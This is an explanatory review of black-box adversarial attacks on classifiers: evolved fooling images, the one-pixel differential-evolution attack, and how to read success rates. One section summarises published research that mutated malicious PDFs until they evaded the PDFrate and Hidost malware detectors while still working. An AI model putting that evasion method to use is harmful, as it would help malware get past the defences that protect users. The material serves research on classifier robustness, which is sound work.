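# Evolutionary and Bayesian-optimization attacks on machine-learning classifiers

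## Black-box attacks, search spaces and optimizers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, the classifier might label a photo of a dog as a teapot, though a person can't tell the altered photo from the original. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) traces the research back to spam filters in the mid-2000s. It credits a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues with reviving the research by showing how easily deep image classifiers fail.

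Most of the best-known attacks use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's error fastest. Computing gradients requires full access to the model. Other attacks avoid gradients by submitting a changed input, reading the classifier's answer, and using that answer to choose the next change. Evolutionary methods and Bayesian optimization, both much older than the study of adversarial examples, provide rules for making that choice.

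### The attack as an optimization problem

Take a classifier f that returns a score f_k(x) for every class k, and an image x of true class y whose d pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker wants a perturbation δ, the change added to the image, that solves

maximize L(f(x + δ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The radius ε caps the size of the perturbation, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. Size can mean the largest change to any entry (the L-infinity norm), the Euclidean length (L2) or the number of entries changed (L0).

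For black-box work the most useful loss is the margin between the best wrong class and the right one:

L = max_{k≠y} f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 0.70 and its runner-up, "wolf", 0.20. The margin is −0.50. A perturbation that moves the scores to 0.45 and 0.48 brings the margin to +0.03, and the attack has succeeded, because any positive value means a wrong label. This is the untargeted version, in which any mistake will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong class t in advance and maximizes

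L = f_t(x + δ) − max_{k≠t} f_k(x + δ)

so that t has to beat every other class. That is a good deal harder. Meunier and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, a query being one evaluation of the attacked model on one input.

Papers differ in how they write the margin. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, flip its sign and minimize it, while Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, also cut it off at zero so that the search stops on success. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used a targeted margin in their 2017 gradient attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes it alongside an earlier attack that used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability. When Meunier and colleagues replaced cross-entropy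 with a margin loss, one of their optimizers needed 347 queries on average instead of 510, and its success rate rose from 97.3% to 98.8%, though they call the two sets of results comparable.

### Solving it with gradients

The standard method for an attacker who has the model is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeats two steps. The first moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under an L-infinity bound, this changes every pixel by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The second step is a projection, which under this bound clips any pixel's total change from its original value to at most ε. Each iteration replaces the perturbation δ with Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss and Π is the projection.

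A few gradient steps usually suffice, even though the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks and gradient steps find only the nearest. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart, at angles close to 90° to one another, but almost equal in height. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

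### When only scores or labels are visible

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. If the attack is score-based, the model returns class probabilities or the raw scores behind them (logits), so the attacker can compute the loss at any chosen point but cannot compute its gradient directly.

An attacker who cannot see the gradient can estimate it by changing each input value slightly in turn and measuring the loss. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) calculated that estimating a single gradient this way would take 268,204 queries for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier with 268,203 input values. The paper also found that an attack can succeed with a much rougher estimate. When a random 20% of the gradient's signs were correct and the rest were set at random, one step at radius 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.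 Natural evolution strategies (NES), though named as an evolutionary method, produces a rough gradient estimate from random probes, and the paper proved it nearly equivalent to fitting the gradient by least squares. Some "gradient-free" attacks therefore approximate a gradient that the attacker cannot see.

An attacker who sees only labels has much less information, because almost every small change leaves the label the same and so doesn't show whether the change helped. As Zheng and colleagues explain, label-only attacks therefore usually start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and reduce its distance to the original image while keeping the label wrong.

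An attacker can also use few queries or none by running PGD on a substitute network, another classifier trained for the same task, and hoping that the resulting example transfers to the target. Many papers call this network a surrogate, which can be confusing because Bayesian optimization uses the same word for something else.

### Two loops

An evolutionary method keeps a population of candidate perturbations. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give the generic loop:

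1. Score every candidate by its fitness, in this setting usually the margin loss or a class probability.
2. Select parents, favouring the fitter ones.
3. Produce offspring by recombining parents (taking some entries from one and some from another) and mutating the result at random.
4. Choose the survivors from parents and offspring together, and go back to step 2.

Each new candidate requires a query, so 50 offspring per generation use up a budget of 10,000 queries in 200 generations. The (1+1) evolution strategy is among the simplest in the family, with one parent and one child. In the version that Meunier and colleagues give, the child replaces the parent if it is at least as good, and the step size then doubles. After a failure, the step size shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power ¼, so the two adjustments cancel when one proposal in five succeeds. Without the step-size rule, the method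 is random search, which repeatedly proposes a change and keeps it if the score improves. CMA-ES is more elaborate and uses its successes to learn which directions of change work well together.

Bayesian optimization spends more thought on each query. It begins with a few trial perturbations and their scores, and then:

1. Fit a surrogate to all the queries so far. This is a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of any untried perturbation together with the uncertainty of the prediction.
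2. Find the perturbation that looks most promising, because its predicted score is high or because the surrogate is very unsure about it.
3. Query the classifier there, add the answer to the data, and return to step 1.

Step 2 uses only the surrogate, so it requires no queries, however long it takes. This suits problems where queries must be kept to a minimum and there are few unknowns. With many unknowns, the surrogate has too little data to make useful predictions. Meunier and colleagues decided against Bayesian optimization for their own attack because the initial sampling alone needs a number of queries proportional to the dimension.

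### The search space and the optimizer

Both loops vary a list of numbers, which the attacker must choose. Changing every pixel of a 224×224 colour image independently in each colour channel takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the attacker instead divides the image into a 50×50 grid and applies the same change to every pixel in a tile within a given channel, the search needs only 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 numbers, about a twentieth as many, with no change to the optimizer. The attacker can also restrict the search to the corners of the space, where every number is either +ε or −ε, which turns the problem into a long series of binary choices.

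The search space is the set of perturbations that an attack can express, and the optimizer is the rule that picks the next one to try. A smaller space is easier to search, but it may leave out the perturbations that work, which no optimizer can then find. For photographs, dividing the image into square tiles is a good way to shrink the space. Ilyas and colleagues measured gradients on 5,000 images and found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over each tile keeps much of its direction.

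If CMA-ES on tiles beats a genetic algorithm on raw pixels, the result alone cannot show whether the improvement came from the search space or the optimizer, because both changed. An experiment can isolate the effect of one by holding the other fixed, as Meunier and colleagues did when they ran several optimizers over the same tiles. In practice, the distinction between search space and optimizer can blur. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, use an optimizer that proposes only square changes at random positions, which provides some of the benefit of a smaller search space.

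### Reading success rates and query counts

Papers usually report an attack's success rate (the share of correctly classified inputs on which it works) and its average number of queries. Neither figure is very informative without the conditions under which it was measured. *Back in Black* (2021) finds that papers differ on whether a "successful" adversarial example must cause a misclassification, stay within a query budget or stay within a perturbation bound.

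The perturbation radius and the target model can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. Meunier and colleagues worked mainly at ε = 0.05, more than three times the 4/255 that the RobustBench leaderboard uses for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report in *RobustBlack* that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). A low success rate does little to show that a model is robust, since a stronger search might find adversarial examples that this one missed.

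Query averages mislead in a subtler way because authors usually average over successes only. If an attack fails on every hard image, the average excludes the queries it spent on those images. A hypothetical example has two attacks, ten images and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy images | 200 queries each | 100 queries each |
| Four hard images | fails | 3,000 queries each |
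| One very hard image | fails | fails |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average over successes | 200 | 1,389 |
| Average over the five images both fool | 200 | 100 |
| Average over all ten, failures counted as 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,250 |

Attack B does at least as well as the other attack on every image and better on nine, but the usual average makes it appear to need seven times as many queries.

Published results show the same reversal. In the L2 comparison that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT, an attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), averaged 651 queries against 1,100 for their own Square Attack. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all three attacks in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Even without that restriction, Square Attack had the lower median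 over successes, at 385 queries against 564. Ilyas and colleagues reported a milder case under the L-infinity norm. NES averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of images, while one of their own attacks averaged 1,781 and failed on 11.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, their attack averaged only 1,214.

The bias is systematic because the same images tend to be hard for different attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that inputs far from the classifier's decision boundary require more queries across many different methods. An attack that succeeds on more of the hard images therefore nearly always has a higher average query count.

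Several corrections are in use. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) adds an average over the images that the weakest attack fooled, which is fair but ignores the hard images, where strong attacks differ most. The supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts each failure as 10,000 queries, so the average depends heavily on the chosen cap. The full curve of success rate against queries is the most informative option, and *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) plots it alongside its averages. A reader can then fix a query budget and compare success rates, or fix a success rate and compare query counts. In the invented case, both attacks would reach 50% success within a budget of 2,000 queries, with B twice as fast.

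### New kinds of example, or fewer queries?

Evolutionary and Bayesian attacks could save queries, but it would be more interesting if they found adversarial examples that gradients do not lead to, perhaps on the isolated peaks that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out. Finding a different-looking perturbation is not enough, since PGD itself reaches perturbations almost at right angles to one another when it starts from different points. Better evidence would be an input on which a well-run PGD attack fails and one of these methods succeeds at the same radius, or a type of change for which no usable gradient exists. Have evolutionary and Bayesian attacks found such examples, or have they mostly found the familiar kind with fewer queries?

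## Evolved images and evolved malware, 2014 to 2016

Evolutionary attacks on classifiers began with face detectors. *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces* (2012) describes a system that used genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs, to draw images that an off-the-shelf detector would accept as faces. The detector's yes-or-no answer gave evolution too little guidance, so the system computed fitness from intermediate results inside the detector. Machado, Correia and Romero (2012), in *Improving Face Detection*, evolved images that a classifier got wrong and added them to its training data to improve it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolution to attack deep networks.

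### Images evolved from scratch

Nguyen and colleagues evolved what they called fooling images, which a network assigns to a class with high confidence although a person sees no such object in them. They did not start from a photograph, so their attack had no perturbation or radius. They targeted LeNet, a small network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories with an error rate of 42.6%.

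An image's fitness for a class was the network's confidence in that class. The search used MAP-Elites (short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites"), which works on all classes together, whereas a standard evolutionary search would work on one at a time. MAP-Elites keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a random image from the archive, mutates it, runs the result through the network and compares its score for each class with that of the image archived for that class. Suppose a mutated copy of the "bagel" image scores 0.30 for "pretzel", and the current pretzel image scores only 0.22. The copy becomes the new pretzel image, even if it scores lower for "bagel" than the original did.

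MAP-Elites saved computation, but the results did not depend on it. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" reports that evolving images for one class at a time led to the same findings, though it doesn't show the data.

### Direct pixels and pattern-generating networks

The experiment used two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that an evolutionary algorithm can mutate it. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, with 784 for an MNIST digit and 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. The algorithm starts from random noise and changes each value independently, at first with a probability of 10%.

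The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it at every pixel produces the whole image. Its nodes apply simple functions that create regular patterns. For example, a sine of the vertical coordinate repeats a pattern from top to bottom, and a Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves mirror each other. Evolution changes the connections, weights and functions and gradually adds nodes. Because the same network computes every pixel, a single mutation can alter the entire image in a coordinated way.

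The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with CPPNs were mostly abstract patterns, which the networks classified with high confidence. The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures. Visitors to PicBreeder, a website where people breed CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, had already made some that both people and AlexNet could identify.

| Median confidence | Direct pixels | CPPN |
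|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.99% after 200 generations | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| ImageNet | 21.59% after 20,000 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

On MNIST, both encodings reached near-maximum confidence, so the results don't show which is better. On ImageNet, the CPPN encoding reached four times the direct encoding's median confidence in a quarter of the generations. Its median of 88.11% is close to the 86.7% median that AlexNet gives to real photographs it classifies correctly. The direct encoding still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

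Both ImageNet experiments used the same target network, fitness and selection rule, so most of the difference must come from the encoding and its mutations. The direct encoding can express essentially any picture that a CPPN can produce. Its search space therefore included images that AlexNet would label with high confidence, but evolution did not find them by changing 196,608 numbers independently.

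One attempted defence also depended on the encoding. Nguyen and colleagues put CPPN fooling images into an extra class, retrained AlexNet, and evolved new CPPN images against the retrained network. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the extra class, which suggests that it had learned to detect the CPPN style and might have been much less resistant to fooling images made another way. On MNIST, the defence failed even against CPPN images, which still reached a median confidence of 99.15% after 14 rounds of retraining.

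Some of the images exploited weaknesses shared by more than one network. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Could people recognize them?

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the claim that the CPPN images are unrecognizable in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people the images and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen, where the other label was random. People chose correctly 74% of the time.

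Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than it had seemed to show. When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on even half of the images. The researchers then ran their own test with four labels per image, choosing wrong answers that shared the image's colours or shapes. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A few of the images, such as one of a chain-link fence, do look like their class, but most only vaguely suggest it.

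### Gradients could do it too

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, then repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The images were again mostly unrecognizable, though they looked different from both types of evolved image.

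Evolution was therefore not needed to discover that such images exist. Gradient ascent succeeded on raw pixels, where evolution had reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, so the optimizer mattered as well as the search space. The comparison is loose because the paper reports gradient results for 20 classes and evolution results for all 1,000. It also does not use gradients to adjust a CPPN, which would have shown whether evolution had any advantage in that search space.

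Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replied the same month that evolution was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They found that random noise was often enough to fool a classifier. One MNIST network gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of pure noise images. Making a classifier predict a chosen class is harder, but on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a single gradient step from random noise worked 75.3% of the time on average. For "airplane", the hardest class, it worked 24.7% of the time, so a few attempts would usually be enough.

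This task was easier than Nguyen and colleagues' because it had only ten classes and counted an image as a success at 50% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their method might do worse with more classes. But Nguyen and colleagues had already reached 99.99% confidence on ImageNet by running gradient ascent on AlexNet, so evolution was not the only option even with more classes.

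Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the rich geometric structure of the evolved images came from the search procedure, and that images without it could also fool a network. The evidence mostly supports them, since noise and gradient ascent both produce such images. However, the repetition that the CPPN encoding made likely did have some effect. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from CPPN images, the network's confidence often dropped, though only slightly.

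### Evolving malware that still works

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a PDF file contains malware. The attacker starts with a malicious file that the detector catches and tries to modify it so that it passes as harmless. The file may change by any amount, as long as the malware still does the same damage.

The authors chose two detectors that judge a file by its structure without running it:

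- PDFrate has 1,000 decision trees that vote on properties such as the number of fonts and the length of objects. Its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the usual threshold is 0.5. The authors attacked a local reimplementation that uses 135 such properties.
- Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural paths appear in the file and feeds the answers to a support vector machine, which scores the file by its distance from a learned boundary. Its designers built it to resist evasion. In their own test on 5,000 malicious files, what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of its type raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30.

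A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, so it is well suited to genetic programming. Each mutation deletes an object, replaces it or inserts another after it, with new objects taken from three harmless PDFs. Every object has a 10% chance of mutating. The attack does not use crossover, the recombination of two parents, because mutation alone was enough.

Many of these changes break the malware, so Xu and colleagues needed an oracle, a test of whether a variant still works. They opened each variant in a virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and checked whether it contacted the same web addresses as the original. A working variant's fitness depended on how harmless the detector rated it. For PDFrate, fitness was 0.5 minus the detector's score, so any positive value meant the variant had evaded detection. A broken variant received the lowest possible fitness,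 and the search replaced it with the original file or one of the best variants so far. Each search had a population of 48 and ran for at most 20 generations, or roughly 960 variants. The system also saved successful sequences of mutations and tried them on other files.

The researchers began with an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500 that worked in their virtual machine and that both detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, caught. The attack evaded both detectors with all 500. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. The virtual machines accounted for most of that time.

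Inserting a single page object was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In one example, adding several pages cut the score from 0.998 to 0.43, mainly because the number of fonts rose from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely include text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a warning sign, although the number of fonts does not affect whether a file is dangerous.

Variants evolved against Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but variants evolved against PDFrate fooled Hidost for only two. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the detectors' features. Changing a file's structure enough to fool Hidost also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but inserting extra pages has little effect on the paths that Hidost checks.

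### Why gradients were not an option

Nguyen and colleagues did not need evolution to produce their images, because they had the networks on their own computers and could compute gradients. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the malware detectors' scores, but even full access to the detectors would not have made a standard gradient attack practical.

PDFrate's score changes only when a tree switches its vote, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Hidost's score varies smoothly with its inputs, but those inputs are binary and record only whether each path is present. A gradient could still suggest which paths to add or remove, but the attacker would then have to build a real PDF with that combination, and adding or removing one object often changes several features together. The oracle is a further obstacle because it shows only whether the malware ran, not how to repair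 a file that failed.

According to Xu and colleagues, two earlier studies of PDF detectors, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Hidost's designers, changed the detector's input features directly and never produced working malware. Both also assumed that an attacker could only add content, since deleting anything might break the file. The evolutionary search by Xu and colleagues could also delete content, and 73% of the variants that evaded Hidost had lost at least one feature. Dong and colleagues say evolution is useful for programs and other structured objects because it needs only a way to vary a candidate and a way to score it.

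Some kind of search over real files was therefore almost necessary, but it is less clear that the search had to be evolutionary. Xu and colleagues describe their method as essentially random search and do not compare it with mutation without selection. Selection can hardly have mattered for the 155 files that needed only one inserted page. It probably helped with the hardest 100 files, where the sequences that evaded PDFrate contained 48 to 354 mutations, although many of these may have been unnecessary.

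*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports an attack that evaded the same two detectors every time without access to their scores, and outperformed earlier attacks that used them. The attack still needed a measure of progress to guide its search, so it constructed one from the limited information available.

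## The one-pixel attack and differential evolution, 2017 to 2019

Changing a single pixel of a photograph can change a network's classification. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used an evolutionary search to find such pixels. The attack can change only one pixel, but to any colour, whereas most attacks on images can change every pixel slightly. It therefore limits the perturbation's L0 size (counting a pixel as one entry, though it holds three colour values) but not its L-infinity size.

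The one-pixel attack is score-based and uses differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. Like other evolutionary methods, differential evolution keeps a population of candidates, but it derives the size and direction of each mutation from the differences between existing candidates.

### How the attack picks a pixel

A candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255. The attack starts with 400 candidates. It draws their coordinates evenly from the whole image and their colours from a Gaussian with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. In each generation it then makes one child for each of the 400 candidates:

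child = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3)

Here x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3 are three different candidates picked at random, and the scale factor F is 0.5.

Su and colleagues printed this formula with a plus sign inside the bracket, which is almost certainly a misprint. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), has the same plus sign but describes the step as adding the difference between two candidates. A sum would also push children towards the edge of the image or past it. For example, three candidates at column 16 of a 32-column image would produce a child at 16 + 0.5 × (16 + 16) = 32.

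With the minus sign, one invented child works out as follows:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| x_r2 | 14 | 12 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| x_r3 | 8 | 16 | 150 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.5 · (x_r2 − x_r3) | 3 | −2 | 50 | −10 | 10 |
| Child | 13 | 18 | 250 | 30 | 100 |

The attack gives the pixel at column 13, row 18 the new colour, queries the network, and compares the child with its parent, the candidate it would replace. Suppose the goal is to make the network classify a dog as a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.12 for the parent. A child that scores 0.19 replaces the parent, while one that scores 0.10 is discarded. Many versions of differential evolution also have a crossover step that mixes the child with its parent. Su and colleagues left this step out, so the child inherits nothing from its parent.

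Each child can take only one place in the population, so a single good candidate cannot quickly fill it with offspring, and the search can explore several parts of the image at once. When candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences between them shrink and so do the mutations, so the method needs no separate rule for the step size.

A run lasted at most 100 generations, or 40,000 queries plus 400 for the initial population. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a candidate's fitness was the probability of the target class, and the run stopped early once that probability passed 50%. The ImageNet attack was untargeted. It was designed to lower the probability of the true class and stopped once that fell below 5%.

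### How many images one pixel could change

Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32×32 pixels: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. For the main experiment, they took 500 images per network from a test set on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each of the other classes, and counted an untargeted success if at least one worked. They also attacked the original CIFAR-10 test set and tried changing random pixels in the Kaggle images.

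| Untargeted success rate | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, random pixels | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The paper's headline figure of 68.36% is the average of the three rates in the first row. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular class, succeeded much less often, at 17% to 23% on the Kaggle images. Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the targeted rate on AllConv from 19.82% to 40.57% and the untargeted rate from 68.71% to 86.53%.

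On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of images. The test used only 150 images, so the true rate could be between about 11% and 23% from sampling error alone.

### Why the published rates differ

Surveys often quote a success rate of 70.97% from an earlier revision of *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. A later version gives 67.97%. This difference is small compared with the drop from the Kaggle images to the original test set, where the rates were between 22.60% and 35.20%.

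One reason for the drop is image quality. Su and colleagues noticed that some of the Kaggle images were rotated, clipped or blurred, or already contained a few bad pixels. They suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images, which made the attack harder.

The researchers also chose images differently in the two experiments. On the original test set, they used only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they used all images and treated the network's prediction as the true label. So if the network mistook a cat for a dog, an attack that changed its answer to "cat" counted as a success, even though it corrected the mistake.

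Misclassified images probably account for only part of the gap. The paper lists accuracies of 85% to 88% for the three networks. If those accuracies hold for the Kaggle images, the attack must have worked on at least 57% to 69% of the correctly classified images, depending on the network, even if it succeeded on every misclassified one.

Other differences between the experiments matter less. Su and colleagues made small changes to AllConv and NiN before the second experiment, but they list none for VGG16, and the success rate against it still fell by half. The method of untargeted attack also makes little difference. On the original test set, running nine targeted attacks per image gave success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%. These are close to the rates in the table, which come from a single attack that only lowers the true class's probability, although the nine targeted attacks used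 a smaller population and fewer generations.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, used the stricter count, which excludes any image that the network misclassified before the attack. On CIFAR-10, they report success rates of 59% against LeNet and 33% against the much deeper ResNet. The ResNet rate is in line with the earlier results on the original test set, so about one-third is a better guide to the attack's strength against networks of that period than the headline 68%.

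The attack also produced less confident errors on ImageNet. When it succeeded there, AlexNet gave its wrong answer an average probability of only 22.91%, compared with 73.22% for the three networks on the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues attribute this to the fitness function, which rewarded a candidate for lowering the true class's probability but not for raising any other's. An attack succeeded if any other class ended up with a higher probability than the true one. The researchers also describe AlexNet's output after the attack as nearly uniform across the 1,000 classes, which is an overstatement, because a uniform output would give each class 0.1%.

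### Was differential evolution needed?

In the table, differential evolution appears to far outperform random search, especially on VGG16, but Su and colleagues describe the random search inconsistently. They first say it tried 100 random pixels with random colours on each image, then say both methods had 80,000 evaluations.

If random search had only 100 tries, its results are impressive, because it fooled AllConv on half of the images while differential evolution used an average of 16,000 queries per adversarial image on the same network. If it had 80,000 tries, it would have tried each of the 1,024 pixels about 78 times, and its failures would be much stronger evidence for differential evolution.

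Even then, the colours might explain some of the difference. About a third of the values drawn from the attack's initial Gaussian fall below 0 or above 255. If the attack clipped these to 0 or 255, many of its first candidates had at least one channel at one of those limits, which is rare in random colours.

Extreme colours are also the basis of a simpler attack that needs no evolution. If a class's probability tends to keep rising or falling as one colour channel changes, the best value for that channel is 0 or 255. Three channels with two values each give eight colours, such as black, white and pure red. An attacker could try all eight at every position, and the cost follows from simple arithmetic:

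| | Queries |
|---|---|
| Eight colours at each of 1,024 positions | 8,192 |
| One run of differential evolution, at most | 40,000 |
| Nine targeted runs, at most | 360,000 |

The last two figures exclude the initial populations. Since the network returns the probabilities of all ten classes, one sweep of 8,192 queries would test all nine target classes at once, while differential evolution started a new run for each. The sweep would also use fewer queries than Su and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, for which they report averages of 12,400 to 20,000.

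This calculation gives the number of queries the sweep needs, but not how often it succeeds. Because networks are not linear, for some images only an intermediate colour may work. Differential evolution might therefore find pixels that the sweep misses. Trying every colour at every position would find them too, but would take about 17 billion queries.

The successful attacks changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 on average. Setting a channel to 0 or 255 at random changes it by 127.5 on average, whatever its starting value, while a random colour usually changes it by less. The successful pixels therefore probably had colours near the extremes, which suggests that a search limited to extreme colours would miss few successful attacks.

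On CIFAR-10, the attack probably succeeded mostly because the search space was small enough to cover almost completely. But a 227×227 ImageNet image has 51,529 positions, so a full sweep would take 412,232 queries, about ten times the limit for differential evolution. Guided search is useful there, but Su and colleagues did not test whether it had to be differential evolution. Sparse-RS, a later attack that changes a few pixels, uses random search instead, and a 2024 study directly compared several optimizers on the one-pixel problem.

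One-pixel examples differ from the usual PGD examples, which change many pixels by small amounts, because the attack limits the number of pixels it can change. Differential evolution isn't the cause of this difference, since an attacker with access to the model could also use gradients to choose a single pixel and its colour.

### Five pixels and other settings

A single bright pixel can be easy to notice. In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues therefore spread the change over five pixels and penalized strong colours. A candidate now had 25 numbers, and the search minimized

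fitness = 0.25 · (probability of the true class) + 0.75 · (colour cost)

where the colour cost grows with the average change to the pixels. The penalty worked. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the average change per channel was between 15 and 25, about a sixth of what the one-pixel attack had needed. The best settings reached success rates of 72.29% on AllConv, 78.24% on NiN and 61.28% on VGG16. The 2017 paper had reported 86.34% with five pixels and no penalty, so the fainter colours probably cost some successes.

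The study's main purpose was to compare versions of differential evolution. It kept the population of 400 and the limit of 100 generations, and varied the settings on AllConv one at a time. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the mutations larger, increased the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average colour change grew from 20.32 to 25.71. Su and colleagues suggest that good candidates cluster together, where small steps can find fainter versions of a perturbation that already works.

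They also tried crossover, which copied positions, colours or both from the parent into the child with various probabilities. Across nine combinations, the success rate stayed between 70.86% and 72.29%, a range of about seven images out of 500. They conclude that a pixel's position and colour work only as a pair, so transferring one without the other does not help. If so, frequent crossover should have wasted many queries and lowered the success rate, but it did not. The search may have had enough queries for crossover not to matter.

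F mattered more on other networks, but its effect was not consistent. With little crossover, raising F from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the success rate on VGG16 from 56.49% to 61.28% but lowered it on AlexNet from 31.87% to 26.69%. The AlexNet test had only 250 images, so the drop amounts to about 13 images.

All these versions searched the same space, so the experiment isolates the effect of the settings, which was small on AllConv. The experiment does not show how differential evolution compares with a different optimizer. An exhaustive search is impossible with five pixels, since even eight colours give about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations. A greedy attack could sweep the image in those eight colours for the best single pixel, keep it, and repeat four times. At 8,192 queries per sweep, that would take 40,960 queries, almost the same as the 40,000 that differential evolution used on average.

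An earlier attack by Nina Narodytska and Shiva Kasiviswanathan used a greedy local search. According to figures quoted by Su and colleagues, it fooled an NiN network on 97.89% of images but changed about 33 pixels on average. The comparison therefore shows how much easier the problem becomes with more pixels and doesn't establish which optimizer is better.

### How one pixel's effect spreads

Changing just one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can change how a network classifies it. Vargas and Su looked for an explanation inside the network.

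A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. The next layer does the same to those maps. With 3×3 filters that move one position at a time, a pixel can affect 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third. The part of the image that can affect a given position is called its receptive field, and it grows with each layer in the same way.

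Vargas and Su made this spread visible with what they call propagation maps. They run the original image and the altered one through the network and subtract the feature maps of one from those of the other. For layer i, the map is

PM_i = max_k (FM_{i,k} − FM^adv_{i,k})

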